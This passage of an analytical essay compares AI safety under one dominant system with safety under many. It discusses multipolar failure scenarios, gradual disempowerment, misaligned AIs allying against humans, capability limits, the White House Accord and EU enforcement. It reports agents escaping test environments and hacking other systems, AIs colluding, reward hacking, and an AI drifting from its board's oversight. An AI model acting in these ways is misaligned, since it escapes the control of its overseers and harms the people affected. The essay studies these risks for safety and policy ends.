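| Rivals' response to the next big advance | They take longer to match it than they took last time | They match it in half the time, as Cloutier and colleagues' trend predicts |
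| Tests of open-ended research | One laboratory's AI passes, and no rival's does for six months | Several laboratories' AIs pass within weeks of each other |
| Delay between a model's internal use and its release | It grows to many months | It stays at weeks |

The second row would be the most informative and is the hardest to fill in. Filling it in would take outside studies like METR's, but with fewer redactions, at OpenAI, Google and at least one Chinese laboratory. Epoch AI has made a list of more than sixty research tasks, each rated from 0 to 5 for how far AI automates it. If laboratories reported their progress on such a list, outsiders could see whether AI had moved from writing code to choosing what to study.

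Some striking events would favour neither forecast. FutureSearch gives about a 30% chance that Google will report crossing one of its research-automation thresholds by late 2027. If OpenAI and Anthropic crossed similar thresholds in the same few months, that would be strong evidence of acceleration but little evidence that one of them would dominate. A narrowing gap could also be misleading if it followed an agreement to limit capability, because the leader would have chosen to slow down.

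## Checking whether many systems would be safer than one

Like Altman, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein find the prospect of many AIs reassuring. In their thought experiment, each powerful AI has a 10% chance of being aligned, meaning that its values match humanity's. If one AI defeats all the others, there is a 10% chance that the winner is aligned. If a large number survive, about a tenth of them will be aligned, so people will almost certainly have some powerful advocates. The two philosophers tentatively conclude that humanity would be safer with many AIs than with one.

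### The arithmetic of ten systems

If a world has only ten powerful AIs, and each independently has a 90% chance of being misaligned, the chance that all ten are misaligned is 0.9^10, or about 35%. The chance that at least one is aligned is therefore about 65%.

The ten might instead all be vulnerable to the same flaw, perhaps because every developer trains its models in much the same way. Then either all ten are aligned or none is, and the chance of having an advocate falls back to 10%. The real chance is probably somewhere in between, since models from rival developers already make many of the same mistakes. If there were an even chance that a shared flaw determined whether all ten were aligned, people would have an advocate about 38% of the time.

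But one advocate may not be enough to protect anybody. The odds change quickly if people need more than one.

| Aligned systems needed | Ten independent systems | Ten systems that share one flaw | One dominant system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 26% | 10% | Only one exists |
| 3 | 7% | 10% | Only one exists |
| 5 | 0.2% | 10% | Only one exists |

A dominant system has no rivals, so people need only that one to be aligned. Suppose each system has a 10% chance of being aligned. If people need at least three aligned systems out of ten, and the systems are independent, their chance is only 7%, which is worse than with a single dominant system. Sharing a flaw is no longer a disadvantage in this case, because if the systems avoid the flaw, all ten are aligned.

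Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein write that humanity could survive if a "critical mass" of AIs were aligned. The size of that critical mass matters even more when there are more AIs. With 100 independent AIs, the chance that at least five are aligned is about 98%, but the chance that at least 20 are aligned is 0.2%.

The number of systems that must be aligned depends on what the misaligned ones can do. If one misaligned AI could kill everyone with a pathogen before anyone could respond, all ten would have to be aligned. If each had a 90% chance of being aligned, the chance that all ten were would be 35%, compared with 90% for a single system. Having more systems therefore makes things worse in this case, but it would help if one aligned system could protect everyone.

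A lone aligned AI among ten equally capable AIs would probably fall between these extremes. It could warn people about a plot, inspect the others' work and find security flaws before they did. That might defeat a plan that relied on secrecy, but it would do little against nine AIs using force together. The aligned AI might also be less capable than the others. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, suspects that making an AI safe always reduces its capability somewhat, so aligned AIs would need a significant head start.

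Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also concede that many AIs could fight each other for a long time, with people as civilian casualties. If such conflict were likely enough, taking a one-time risk on a single AI might be safer. Suppose one aligned AI out of ten is enough to protect people, but each year brings a 2% chance of a war between AIs that kills everyone. People's chance of survival would start at 65% and, after 93 years, fall below the 10% they would have had with one dominant AI. If the yearly chance of such a war were 5%, this would take 37 years.

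### Naam's case for checks and balances

Concentrated power is dangerous even if the AI obeys its owner perfectly. *Two AI Futures to Choose From* (Naam, 2026) contrasts a "Singleton" future with a "Plural" one. In the Singleton future, the most trustworthy people happen to be the first to build an overwhelmingly powerful AI, and everyone's safety depends on its design. (This is narrower than Bostrom's singleton, which could be a treaty or a world government.) In the Plural future, nearly everyone has access to powerful AIs, and safety comes from people's ability to check each other.

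Naam expects a world with many AI systems to be messy, with accidents and malicious use. He still prefers it because concentrated power caused some of the worst catastrophes of the last century, whereas the fear of runaway AI comes mostly from thought experiments. He therefore puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks AI is too dangerous to spread widely.

Naam's argument is strong where the danger is a human ruler. A government with the only powerful AI would no longer need the soldiers and officials who can refuse its orders, and nobody outside it could resist. The argument is weaker where the danger is AI itself. Naam points out that the overwhelming majority of technologies have improved people's lives on the whole, but if one had killed everyone, nobody would be left to record it. This record is therefore better evidence about ordinary harm than about extinction.

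Giving everyone access includes giving it to people who want to cause harm. Rod Deyo, a reader of the essay, answered that diversity isn't automatically good and asked Naam to imagine a world with a wonderful variety of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Wide access is safe only if defenders can stop the worst user, and checks and balances work badly against an attack that is over before anyone can respond. There are also options between Naam's two futures, such as a few competing developers under common inspection, where no single owner would control AI and the most dangerous capabilities wouldn't be available to everyone.

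### Critch's production web

Most arguments about how many AIs would be safest assume that the danger comes from particular bad ones. The AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, describes how people could die out without any single AI, firm or person being to blame. In the main version of his story:

1. Competing technology firms sell software that can manage a company. Companies that hand over more decisions make deals faster, so their rivals have to do the same.
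2. Mostly automated companies in materials, construction and utilities start trading with each other and with factories that can build almost anything. Together they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it.
3. Software and robots replace nearly all the workers, who leave with generous retirement packages. Goods become so cheap and plentiful that it is hard to convince a court that anyone has been harmed.
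4. The companies stop using banks run by people because the banks are too slow, which leaves regulators with no useful records. Even the boards can't tell whether their companies are serving humanity or just keeping it content.
5. People finally realize that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival. By then they depend on the companies and can't shut them down. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen gradually run out.

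Critch then changes the details of the story, but it ends the same way each time. Engineers might lose their jobs before managers, or the banks might keep up by automating themselves. In another version, governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract more companies and boom, so the stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. In the fastest version, automated organizations that trade in a new digital currency start covering the Earth with factories in their second year.

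He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to reach the same result whichever agents carry out the steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. People at the front and back can swap places without changing where the group ends up. It may be easier to talk the whole group out of going than just one person.

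In the production web scenario, competition keeps companies automating. If a regulator shut down one company, its customers would go to a rival that was automating just as quickly. Having ten developers instead of one would not help, and might increase the competitive pressure.

War can work in the same way. Critch imagines two countries that deter each other by threatening all-out retaliation, and a faulty sensor that reports an attack. Everyone dies, whether the retaliation is automatic or carried out by human officers following orders to retaliate whenever the system reports an attack. Better sensors would make the accident less likely, but the threats would still be in place.

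One reader of the post thought its weakest assumption was that companies always adopt the most efficient method. Large companies can stay inefficient for years, and customers can turn against a product. Either would slow the process without removing the pressure that causes it.

### Whether aligning each system is enough

Paul Christiano, whose slow-takeoff forecast Kokotajlo had used, questioned the story in the comments on Critch's post. He asked why a company would maximize production if its AIs were aligned with its shareholders. "Aligned" here means only that an AI does what its owner wants, which is narrower than its meaning in the 10% thought experiment.

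Christiano agreed that competition would make such a company automate fully and produce as efficiently as it could. But he argued that competition doesn't determine how the company spends the proceeds, so it could still buy whatever its shareholders wanted, including food and clean water. An aligned AI chief executive that saw a disaster coming would explain it to the board. If the companies let their owners starve instead, their AIs must be misaligned in the ordinary sense, and the remedy is to align each one better.

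He also thought that looking after people would cost very little. He estimated that if one owner saved 95% of their income while everyone else saved 99%, the owner's share of the world would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the savings rate, the share would fall by about 31% instead. Either way, an owner could spend five times the share of income that others do and still keep much of their influence.

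Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree, and that competition can reduce it. He imagined an AI chief executive that at first meets the board regularly to check that it is doing what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without them. The AI warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but any board that stopped alone would fall behind. Small errors also add up, since an AI that gets 99.99% of its decisions right will still make about 100 mistakes in a million.

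Christiano was not persuaded. He thought Critch's story still depended on misalignment, because an AI that keeps its owner happy from one decision to the next while drifting away from what the owner really wants is a central example of it.

A simple example shows which part of this dispute is about definitions and which is about facts. Suppose two companies each earn $10 million a year if both keep the board meetings that supervise their AIs. If only one drops the meetings, it earns $12 million and the other earns $4 million. If both drop them, the unsupervised AIs make expensive mistakes and each company earns $6 million. Each company earns more by dropping the meetings whatever the other does, so a perfectly loyal AI would recommend it, and both companies would end up with $6 million instead of $10 million.

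Loyal AIs would also tell both boards that a binding agreement would earn each company another $4 million. Christiano and Critch therefore disagree mainly about whether the companies could reach and keep such an agreement. Kosoy thought AIs might do much to bring about cooperation, because even an uncooperative AI would have a reason to redesign itself to cooperate if it thought others might do the same.

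Carl Shulman, another participant, thought governments would step in. If each government had an honest AI adviser, the adviser would warn it that the race was about to kill its leaders. A few major powers could then force everyone to slow down, much as they have avoided nuclear war. He still thought the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks, but probably wouldn't.

Critch was less hopeful. In 2021 he estimated at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would race to give up control of their technology until humanity died out this century, and no more than about a 3% chance of a takeover by a single power.

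Shulman's argument works best when power is fairly concentrated, because a few governments can reach an agreement more easily than thousands of companies can. If each party independently has a 95% chance of keeping its word, the chance that everyone does is 90% with two parties, 60% with ten and less than 1% with a hundred. Spreading capability more widely gives people more checks on any one developer, but it increases the number of parties that have to keep a deal.

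Christiano's argument about shareholders is strong. A company whose AIs let its owners die has failed them, and better alignment could prevent that. But a company can serve its owners and still harm everybody else, and people who own nothing would have no company working for them. Another participant pointed out that even shareholders can lose, since a company may raise its share price by poisoning the place where they live. Aligning every AI with its owner therefore doesn't protect everyone, although agreements between companies would do little good if their AIs couldn't be trusted to keep them. Critch himself called work on individual agents and work on competitive pressure "valuable, complementary, and arguably necessary".

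### How racing changes the 10% figure

In the thought experiment, each AI has a 10% chance of being aligned whether there is one developer or ten. But ten developers may have less time for safety work than one. Critch lists AI companies' race to the bottom on safety standards as another robust process, because any company that keeps its standards falls behind. He also cites policy work that found races to the top in other industries, so competition doesn't always have this effect.

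Suppose a single developer that isn't racing anyone has a 10% chance of building an aligned AI. If people need only one aligned AI, ten racing developers are more dangerous than that one only if racing cuts each AI's chance of being aligned to about 1%. At just over 1% each, the chance that at least one of the ten is aligned is still 10%. If people need two, a much smaller drop is enough. Cutting each AI's chance from 10% to 5% lowers the chance of having at least two aligned AIs from 26% to under 9%, which is worse than the single developer's 10%.

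These figures depend on a single developer using the extra time for safety. A developer with no close rival would still hurry if it believed it had one.

### Losing influence gradually

People could also lose control without a race to extinction or a misaligned AI that seizes power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that small improvements in AI could steadily weaken people's influence over the economy, culture and the state.

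People control these systems most obviously through votes and consumer choices. Kulveit and colleagues emphasize that the systems also serve people because they can't run without them. A government needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a company needs workers, so both have to keep enough people reasonably satisfied. If AI does the work, the government and the company lose much less by ignoring people. A ministry run by AI might be very efficient but give citizens no real way to change its decisions.

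At first, people could lose influence while getting richer. Suppose an economy grows tenfold while the share that people control falls from 100% to 20%. People would have twice as much as before, but AI-run organizations would have four times as much as people and could outbid them for land and energy. Later, people might struggle to afford basic necessities.

This possibility weakens Naam's argument from history. Free societies have had many centres of power, but their rulers and employers have also needed ordinary people. A world with thousands of competing AIs could still have many centres of power even if rulers and employers no longer needed ordinary people.

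The process may begin before AIs work alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, predicts that workers will first have to compete with teams of people and AI assistants. If such teams do better than people working alone but produce work that reflects human values less well, companies will keep choosing the teams. More and more important work would then depart from what people value, even with a person involved in all of it.

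Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds this kind of forecast unlikely because it leaves out resistance. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the problem worse but hardly any that would slow it down. People interpret what is happening to them, organize and fight back, and they may also act on what they expect. Customers who think a bank is about to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money, and people who expect AI to displace them could cause a political upheaval before that happens.

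This is a fair criticism of any forecast in which society slides towards disaster without opposition. But resistance depends on the same leverage that Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose, since a strike works only while the employer needs the strikers. People would therefore have to resist fairly early, when AI still seemed to be making most of them better off. Jedlička also expects that resistance could lead to major social conflict, which would bring its own dangers.

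### Alliances that leave people out

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein had another reason for optimism. Even if most AIs were misaligned, people might keep some influence by joining a coalition, as small states do in international politics. Suppose one group of AIs has 48% of the world's power, another has 47% and people have 5%. Neither has a majority alone, so each has a reason to offer people a deal. But the two groups could make a deal with each other and leave people with no influence.

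Thane Ruthenis (2023), in *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, expects the AIs to ally with each other rather than with humans. Very capable AIs might reason so similarly that each could predict what the others would do, and so cooperate without communicating. They might also read each other's code and agree to build a successor that pursued a mixture of their goals. Ruthenis finds both ideas plausible but thinks the much more ordinary advantage of negotiating far faster with each other than with people would be enough.

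The post compares humanity to a tribe that two rival industrial nations want to colonize. The tribe offers to help one nation trap the other. But the nations meet each other much more often than either meets the tribe, and they understand each other better. They soon work out the tribe's plan, and the nation it wanted to trap offers its rival a better deal. The nations don't need to like each other to make a deal that harms the tribe. Similarly, if two AIs exchanged one offer a second while people took a day to reply, the AIs could exchange 86,400 offers before people answered the first.

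A commenter objected that colonial powers mostly fought each other, and that some peoples gained by choosing the right ally. The Cherokee, for example, fared much better than the Pequot. The commenter also expected partly aligned AIs to form a coalition around human interests, much as the Allies did around democracy in the Second World War. Ruthenis asked in return how often colonized peoples had ended up better off by playing both sides.

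The post assumes that every AI is misaligned, while the commenter assumes that some are partly aligned, so the two were partly discussing different situations. If some AIs care about people, those AIs could represent them in negotiations that people are too slow to follow. If none do, people need something that the AIs want and can't simply take. Anthropic's pricing game also showed that rivals don't need superintelligence to collude.

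Another commenter thought developers could make a conspiracy much harder by giving AIs no memory between jobs. An AI would check a patient's treatment plan, forget it, and then assess the structure of a building, without knowing who had asked or whether anyone was watching. That would work for small, separate tasks, but it would be much less practical for the agents companies now want for work lasting days, which need to remember what they have done.

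### Safeguards for a world of many systems

Several kinds of disaster could still happen if capability stays spread across many AIs, and making each AI loyal to its owner would prevent only some of them.

| How many systems could fail people | Would loyalty to owners prevent it? | A safeguard that might |
|---|---|---|
| One AI does irreversible harm | Only if no owner wants the harm | Limits on dangerous capabilities, and defences that don't depend on the AI's aims |
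| Companies drop checks to keep up | Not without an agreement | The same minimum checks for every competitor, with inspections |
| Governments and companies stop needing people | No | Political rights and incomes that don't depend on having a job |
| AIs ally against people | Mostly, unless their owners join in | Monitored communication, and overseers built separately from the AIs they watch |

Most of these safeguards are easier to introduce early. Workers can bargain for a guaranteed income while companies still need them, and governments can inspect AI companies while the companies still rely on courts and banks.

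Common rules may be easier to pass than they look, because companies can gain from them too. In the two-company example, a law requiring both to keep their board meetings would raise each one's earnings from $6 million to $10 million. But each could make an extra $2 million by secretly breaking the law while the other obeyed it, so the government would need inspectors who could detect violations and a fine of more than $2 million.

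## Testing a safety proposal against both forecasts

People who propose safety measures seldom state which forecast they are relying on. A reader can test for it in five steps:

1. Name the failure that the proposal should prevent.
2. List its premises, meaning everything that has to be true for it to prevent that failure.
3. Swap the forecast. If the author expects one dominant system, suppose that capability stays spread out, or the reverse. Keep every other belief the same.
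4. Check whether the proposal would still prevent the failure.
5. Ask whether the author would still want it.

If the author would still want the proposal under the other forecast, their support did not depend on the forecast. The last two steps can give different answers. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions would not stop an AI that could talk the staff into lifting it, but Railway would want the delay anyway, because it has little downside and stops nearly everybody else. An author might also drop a proposal that would still work, because something else is more urgent under the other forecast.

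It is hard to change the forecast of where capability will sit while keeping every other belief the same. OpenAI once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden jump, and it held back its GPT-2 model partly for that reason. It later expected a series of steadily more useful systems, so it began releasing each one and learning from how people used it. In its account of this change, quoted in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, OpenAI ties its safety method to a stated forecast, which organizations rarely do. But that forecast was about how suddenly AI would improve, not how many leading systems there would be, and a sudden jump could happen at three laboratories at once. Someone who swaps "one system" for "many" and also swaps "sudden" for "gradual" won't know which change affected the result.

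### OpenAI's limit on how far AI exceeds people

Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* (OpenAI, 30 November 2026) that developers agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They want to prevent a loss of human control, which they think could happen even if alignment succeeds. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their warning that a perfectly aligned AI "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

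The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal leaves open where the first limit should be, who would check compliance and what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

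For such limits to work, four things have to be true:

- Developers can measure something that rises along with the danger.
- Every developer near the limit accepts it.
- Somebody would notice a breach.
- Safeguards can catch up while developers wait.

OpenAI suggests perplexity as the measurement. A language model gives a probability to each token that might come next in a text. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Its perplexity is e raised to the loss, and lower perplexity means better predictions. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's private code. Its perplexity was therefore about 2.7, meaning it was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.7 equally likely tokens. When the loss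 reached about 0.76, a perplexity of 2.1, OpenAI's models began solving open problems in mathematics.

A small change in perplexity can accompany a very large change in what a model can do, so it is hard to decide where to set a limit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale.

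Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but raised objections to basing a limit on loss:

- **It misses much of what makes a model capable.** Developers measure loss after pretraining, when a model has learned to predict text but has not yet been through reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but Anthropic's internal capability index gives them 127 and 142.5.
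- **Laboratories can't compare their scores.** Each laboratory tests its models on its own code, so a loss of 0.8 at OpenAI and a loss of 0.8 at Anthropic don't mean the same thing.
- **It would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning.** Kaplan warned that this "may be a more dangerous path". Reinforcement learning rewards a model for its results, and a model can learn to get the reward in ways its developer never wanted.

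OpenAI's history supports the first objection. Mowshowitz notes that its pretraining scores barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and that nearly all the progress came from training after pretraining and the shift to reasoning models. A limit set at GPT-4's loss in 2023 would have allowed most of that progress. The scores may also be unreliable, since OpenAI had little unused text to test on.

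In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to measure how much a limit on perplexity would slow progress. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on Epoch AI's capability index still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If closed models behave the same way, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. The index has recently risen by about 14 points a year at the frontier, so it would still rise by about seven. Developers would probably also put more effort into whatever the limit didn't cover, as Kaplan expects.

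If one project is far ahead, the limit has to hold back only that project, and would do so before its system became too strong for anyone to correct. But the project would be measuring itself on private code, and no rival would be close enough to notice cheating or strong enough to punish it, so the proposal would depend almost entirely on the leader's honesty.

If capability stays spread out, breaches are easier to detect because rivals have good reason to watch each other, but getting everyone to accept the limit is harder. If the leading American laboratories stopped tomorrow and the Chinese open-weight developers carried on, the 93-day gap in public models suggests that they could reach the limit by about March 2027. They might advance more slowly after that, with no leader to copy. A patchwork AGI could also exceed the limit without any single model doing so, because the limit applies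 to each model separately.

The limit is therefore useful but has gaps under both forecasts. OpenAI would probably want it under either. Altman and Brockman clearly have several developers in mind, since they praise competition for preventing a concentration of power and argue that careful laboratories would fall behind without shared limits. But they want limits in the first place because people can't control something they can't understand, and that reason applies equally to a single AI.

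OpenAI also has a commercial reason to want shared rules. It says it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped its training environment. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that the company's safety framework lets it relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable system without similar ones. OpenAI would have to admit the change publicly, remain more protective than the rival and judge that the overall risk had not meaningfully increased. Shared limits would make OpenAI less likely to face that choice, whether or not a lead in AI can ever be decisive.

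Kaplan's disagreement with OpenAI doesn't depend on the forecast either. GPT-4o and o1 have similar losses and very different abilities under either forecast. He also wants to pace development, because he thinks AI must not improve itself without human oversight. He suggests placing outside evaluators inside laboratories.

### The White House Accord

President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each company should have internal controls on its models, an internal team and an external auditor that both check the controls, and an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed. The controls should cover biological, chemical and cyber risks,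 and should keep models from breaking into other systems. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently disclosed cases in which models got beyond their test environments.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies agreed on in December. By 31 December 2026 each company must form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum internal standards in place and should aim to convene its board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the commitments remain voluntary.

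The accord should prevent a company from overlooking or ignoring a failure in its own controls. For this to work, the auditors have to see the models that matter, including unreleased ones, and understand them well enough to find problems. The company then has to act on those problems even though it faces no legal penalty for ignoring them. The dangerous systems also have to belong to companies that signed the accord.

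If one of the six companies gained a decisive lead, its internal team and its auditor might be the only people able to notice. An auditor with access to unreleased models could reveal a lead that doesn't show in public test scores, but the auditor would report to the board of the company that stood to gain from it. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, objects that no public authority receives the reports or can impose sanctions. This lack of public oversight would matter most if one company had such a lead.

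If capability stays spread out, the accord has different gaps. It covers each company separately, so an auditor could approve all six without examining how their agents behave together. No Chinese developer signed, and neither did Amazon. The companies did agree to meet regularly to set common standards, and they could eventually use those meetings to deal with risks that no single company controls. But companies that follow common standards may all test for the same things and so overlook the same risks.

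The administration's preference for voluntary commitments has little to do with how many systems there will be, because a government that resists regulation could offer the same terms to one company or to fifty. Trump has resisted new AI rules, called the accord "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

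Most of the criticism also applies under either forecast. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that companies can still define the scope of their own oversight, which would be a problem with any number of companies. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, quotes Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, who wants legal liability, regulation and a change in the "race dynamics" that lead developers to make unsafe decisions. Of these, only the change in race dynamics presupposes several competitors.

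### The European Union's powers over individual models

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to providers with a turnover above €500 million, so a provider with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

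These powers should stop a provider from selling a dangerous model in Europe or from neglecting its risks. They work only if the Commission can identify the model and the company responsible, and can judge the danger from tests of that model. The provider also has to care about European customers or fines, and the Commission has to act before the harm becomes irreversible.

The Commission may soon find out how far these powers reach. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, after both disclosed that agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law exempts research, and therefore this kind of testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026).

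That exemption would be a serious weakness if the single-system forecast is right. One laboratory might develop the most dangerous AI internally and never sell it, so the Commission would have no sale to block. A fine of 3% of a year's turnover would also do little to deter a company that expected its AI to dominate the world economy.

If capability stays spread out, most developers will need customers, and a large market gives the Commission influence over them. It can also apply lessons from one case to the next. But the AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it. A hundred specialist models each trained with a tenth of that number would all fall below the threshold, even if together they could do more than a model above it. Open-weight models are also a problem, because a ban on sales doesn't remove copies people have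 already downloaded.

So the EU's powers work better under the distributed forecast, although they apply to individual models. Sorting proposals by whether they regulate a model or a whole system would lead someone to expect the opposite. The EU would probably want similar powers under either forecast, since it already regulates medicines, machinery and toys by making the company behind each product responsible for it.

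### Which safeguards survive the swap

The same test works for broader types of safeguard. The last column of the table shows the forecast under which each type helps most.

| Safeguard | If one system becomes dominant | If capability stays spread out | Useful under |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | May decide the outcome, if it works before the system is too strong to correct | Makes each agent safer, but every developer has to do it | Both |
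| Monitoring | Gives a warning until the system can evade it | Catches dangerous agents, if it also covers what passes between them | Both |
| Outside audits | Can reveal a hidden lead, but somebody must be able to act on it | Help customers and governments compare developers | Both |
| Limits on capability | Depend on the leader's honesty | Depend on everyone near the limit joining | Both |
| Agent identity and liability rules | Do little once no court can enforce a judgment | Let victims trace an agent to an owner who can pay | Distributed forecast |
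| Open release of model weights | May stop a leader from pulling away, but does little afterwards | Gives both defenders and attackers better tools | Distributed forecast, if defenders gain more |
| Merging projects | Ends the race and leaves more time for safety work | Removes rivals that could correct a failure | Single-system forecast |

Liability is a safeguard that can be valuable under one forecast and nearly worthless under the other. OpenAI faces a class action over the attack its agents carried out on Hugging Face. Duball notes that the plaintiffs reject the agents' autonomy as a sufficient defence. If they win, OpenAI and every other developer will have a reason to supervise agents more carefully, but only because a Californian court can make OpenAI pay.

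Open release and merging are harder to classify because each can change which forecast comes true. A merger creates a dominant project, and releasing a strong model's weights gives followers its capability. Step 3 should therefore swap the author's forecast of what would happen without the proposal. For example, someone who expects ten competing laboratories may want to merge them because ten seems too dangerous.

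Views on open release can also depend on how capable the models are. OpenAI's *ai progress and recommendations* argues that models at around today's level, including most open-source models, should spread everywhere with few additional rules, but it treats superintelligence as a separate case. Someone who shares that view could support releasing one model's weights and oppose releasing the weights of a more capable one, without changing their forecast of how many developers there will be.

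Most people don't hold either forecast with certainty, so a swap from one extreme to the other can exaggerate how much a forecast matters. Suppose a funder can pay for alignment research or for work on liability rules. Alignment research would cut the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points in a world with one dominant system and by 3 in a world with many. Liability rules would cut it by nothing in the first world and by 6 in the second. If p is the probability of a dominant system, the two are equally good when:

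10p + 3(1 − p) = 6(1 − p)

This gives p = 3/13, or about 23%. Two funders who think a dominant system is 30% and 90% likely should both choose alignment research, so their large disagreement about the forecast doesn't affect what they should fund. Funders at 20% and 30% should make different choices, though they might think they more or less agree. The figures are invented, but the method works with anyone's own estimates.

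### Where the link between forecast and approach breaks

Some people who expect many systems still prioritize aligning each one. Christiano expected a slow takeoff with many companies and thought better alignment was the remedy for Critch's production web. Altman prefers a trillion AIs, but he also thinks developers eventually need confidence in each model's goals.

Making an AI safe takes extra time, money and computing power, which people in the field call the alignment tax. If one laboratory is going to win, a lower tax makes the winner more likely to have done the safety work. If hundreds of companies compete, a lower tax makes a common safety rule easier to accept. Most companies might agree to 1% more training time, but hardly any would agree to use a hundred times as much computing power. Research that lowers the alignment tax is therefore worth having under either forecast.

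Expecting one dominant AI doesn't determine someone's approach to safety either. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to overpower everyone, but they want an international treaty. In a 2023 text reproduced by Longterm Wiki, OpenAI's leaders suggested two ways to coordinate the development of superintelligence. Governments could set up a project that many existing efforts would join, or everyone could agree to limit how much frontier capability grows each year. They also thought an international authority would probably have to inspect any sufficiently powerful project, demand audits and restrict the project's work. They were open to a single leading project, but they wanted institutions to oversee it instead of relying only on control of its AI.

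These examples are all prominent people and organizations, who may have thought about the question more than most. The examples refute the claim that the forecast always determines the approach, but they don't show how often it does.

### Other explanations for the disagreement

**Distrust of concentrated power** could lead people to favour whole-system design whichever forecast they accept. Görgen complains that governments in the Global South are bystanders while a few American companies supervise themselves. Aligning the companies' models perfectly would not answer that complaint, because the companies would still be in charge. One way to test this explanation is to ask people whether they would still oppose a merger if the merged project were certain to be technically safe. Those who would are probably worried about who owns the project.

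**Views on what is tractable** can lead people who share a forecast to choose different approaches. Two researchers may both expect one dominant system, but one thinks alignment is solvable within five years and works on it, while the other thinks it is hopeless and campaigns for a treaty. We can test whether such views explain a researcher's choice by asking whether they would take up the approach they neglect if they thought it had an even chance of success.

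Professional training probably also matters. Pachocki suggested a measure that OpenAI had tracked internally since at least 2019. Lawyers tend to think of liability, and product regulators examine products. The effect of training is hard to separate from self-interest, because people usually work for organizations that can use their skills. OpenAI's change of method after GPT-2 is some evidence against it, since the company revised its approach while remaining an AI laboratory. But OpenAI also began selling AI products in the following years, which gave it a commercial reason to prefer releasing models.

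**Whether AI is an agent at all** may be the most important of these explanations, because it could shape both the forecast and the approach. *ai progress and recommendations* describes a school of thought that treats AI as a "normal technology" that society can adapt to with conventional policy, as it did with the printing press. People who hold this view have little reason to expect an AI to seize power, so they are likely to expect many systems. They also have little reason to worry about an AI's aims, so they are likely to prefer rules for companies and users. Their forecast and their approach would go together even if neither caused the other. To test whether the forecast affects the approach, suppose that one company owns by far the most capable AI, but that it is only a tool. If people who hold this view still want rules for the owner and see no need to control the AI as an agent,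 their approach did not depend on the number of systems.

Nobody appears to have surveyed people in AI safety on both how widely they expect capability to spread and which approach they prefer. Even a strong correlation between the answers would not be enough to show that forecasts shape approaches. Suppose 70 out of 100 people who expected one dominant system preferred single-agent control, compared with 40 out of 100 who expected many. If researchers then asked the 70 to assume that capability would stay spread out, and only ten changed their preference, the preference would depend on the forecast for just one in seven of them. If 60 changed, the forecast would shape the preferences of most of that group.

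People are not very good at predicting how they would think under different assumptions, so it would be better to ask the same people every year and see whether those who changed their forecast later changed what they worked on.
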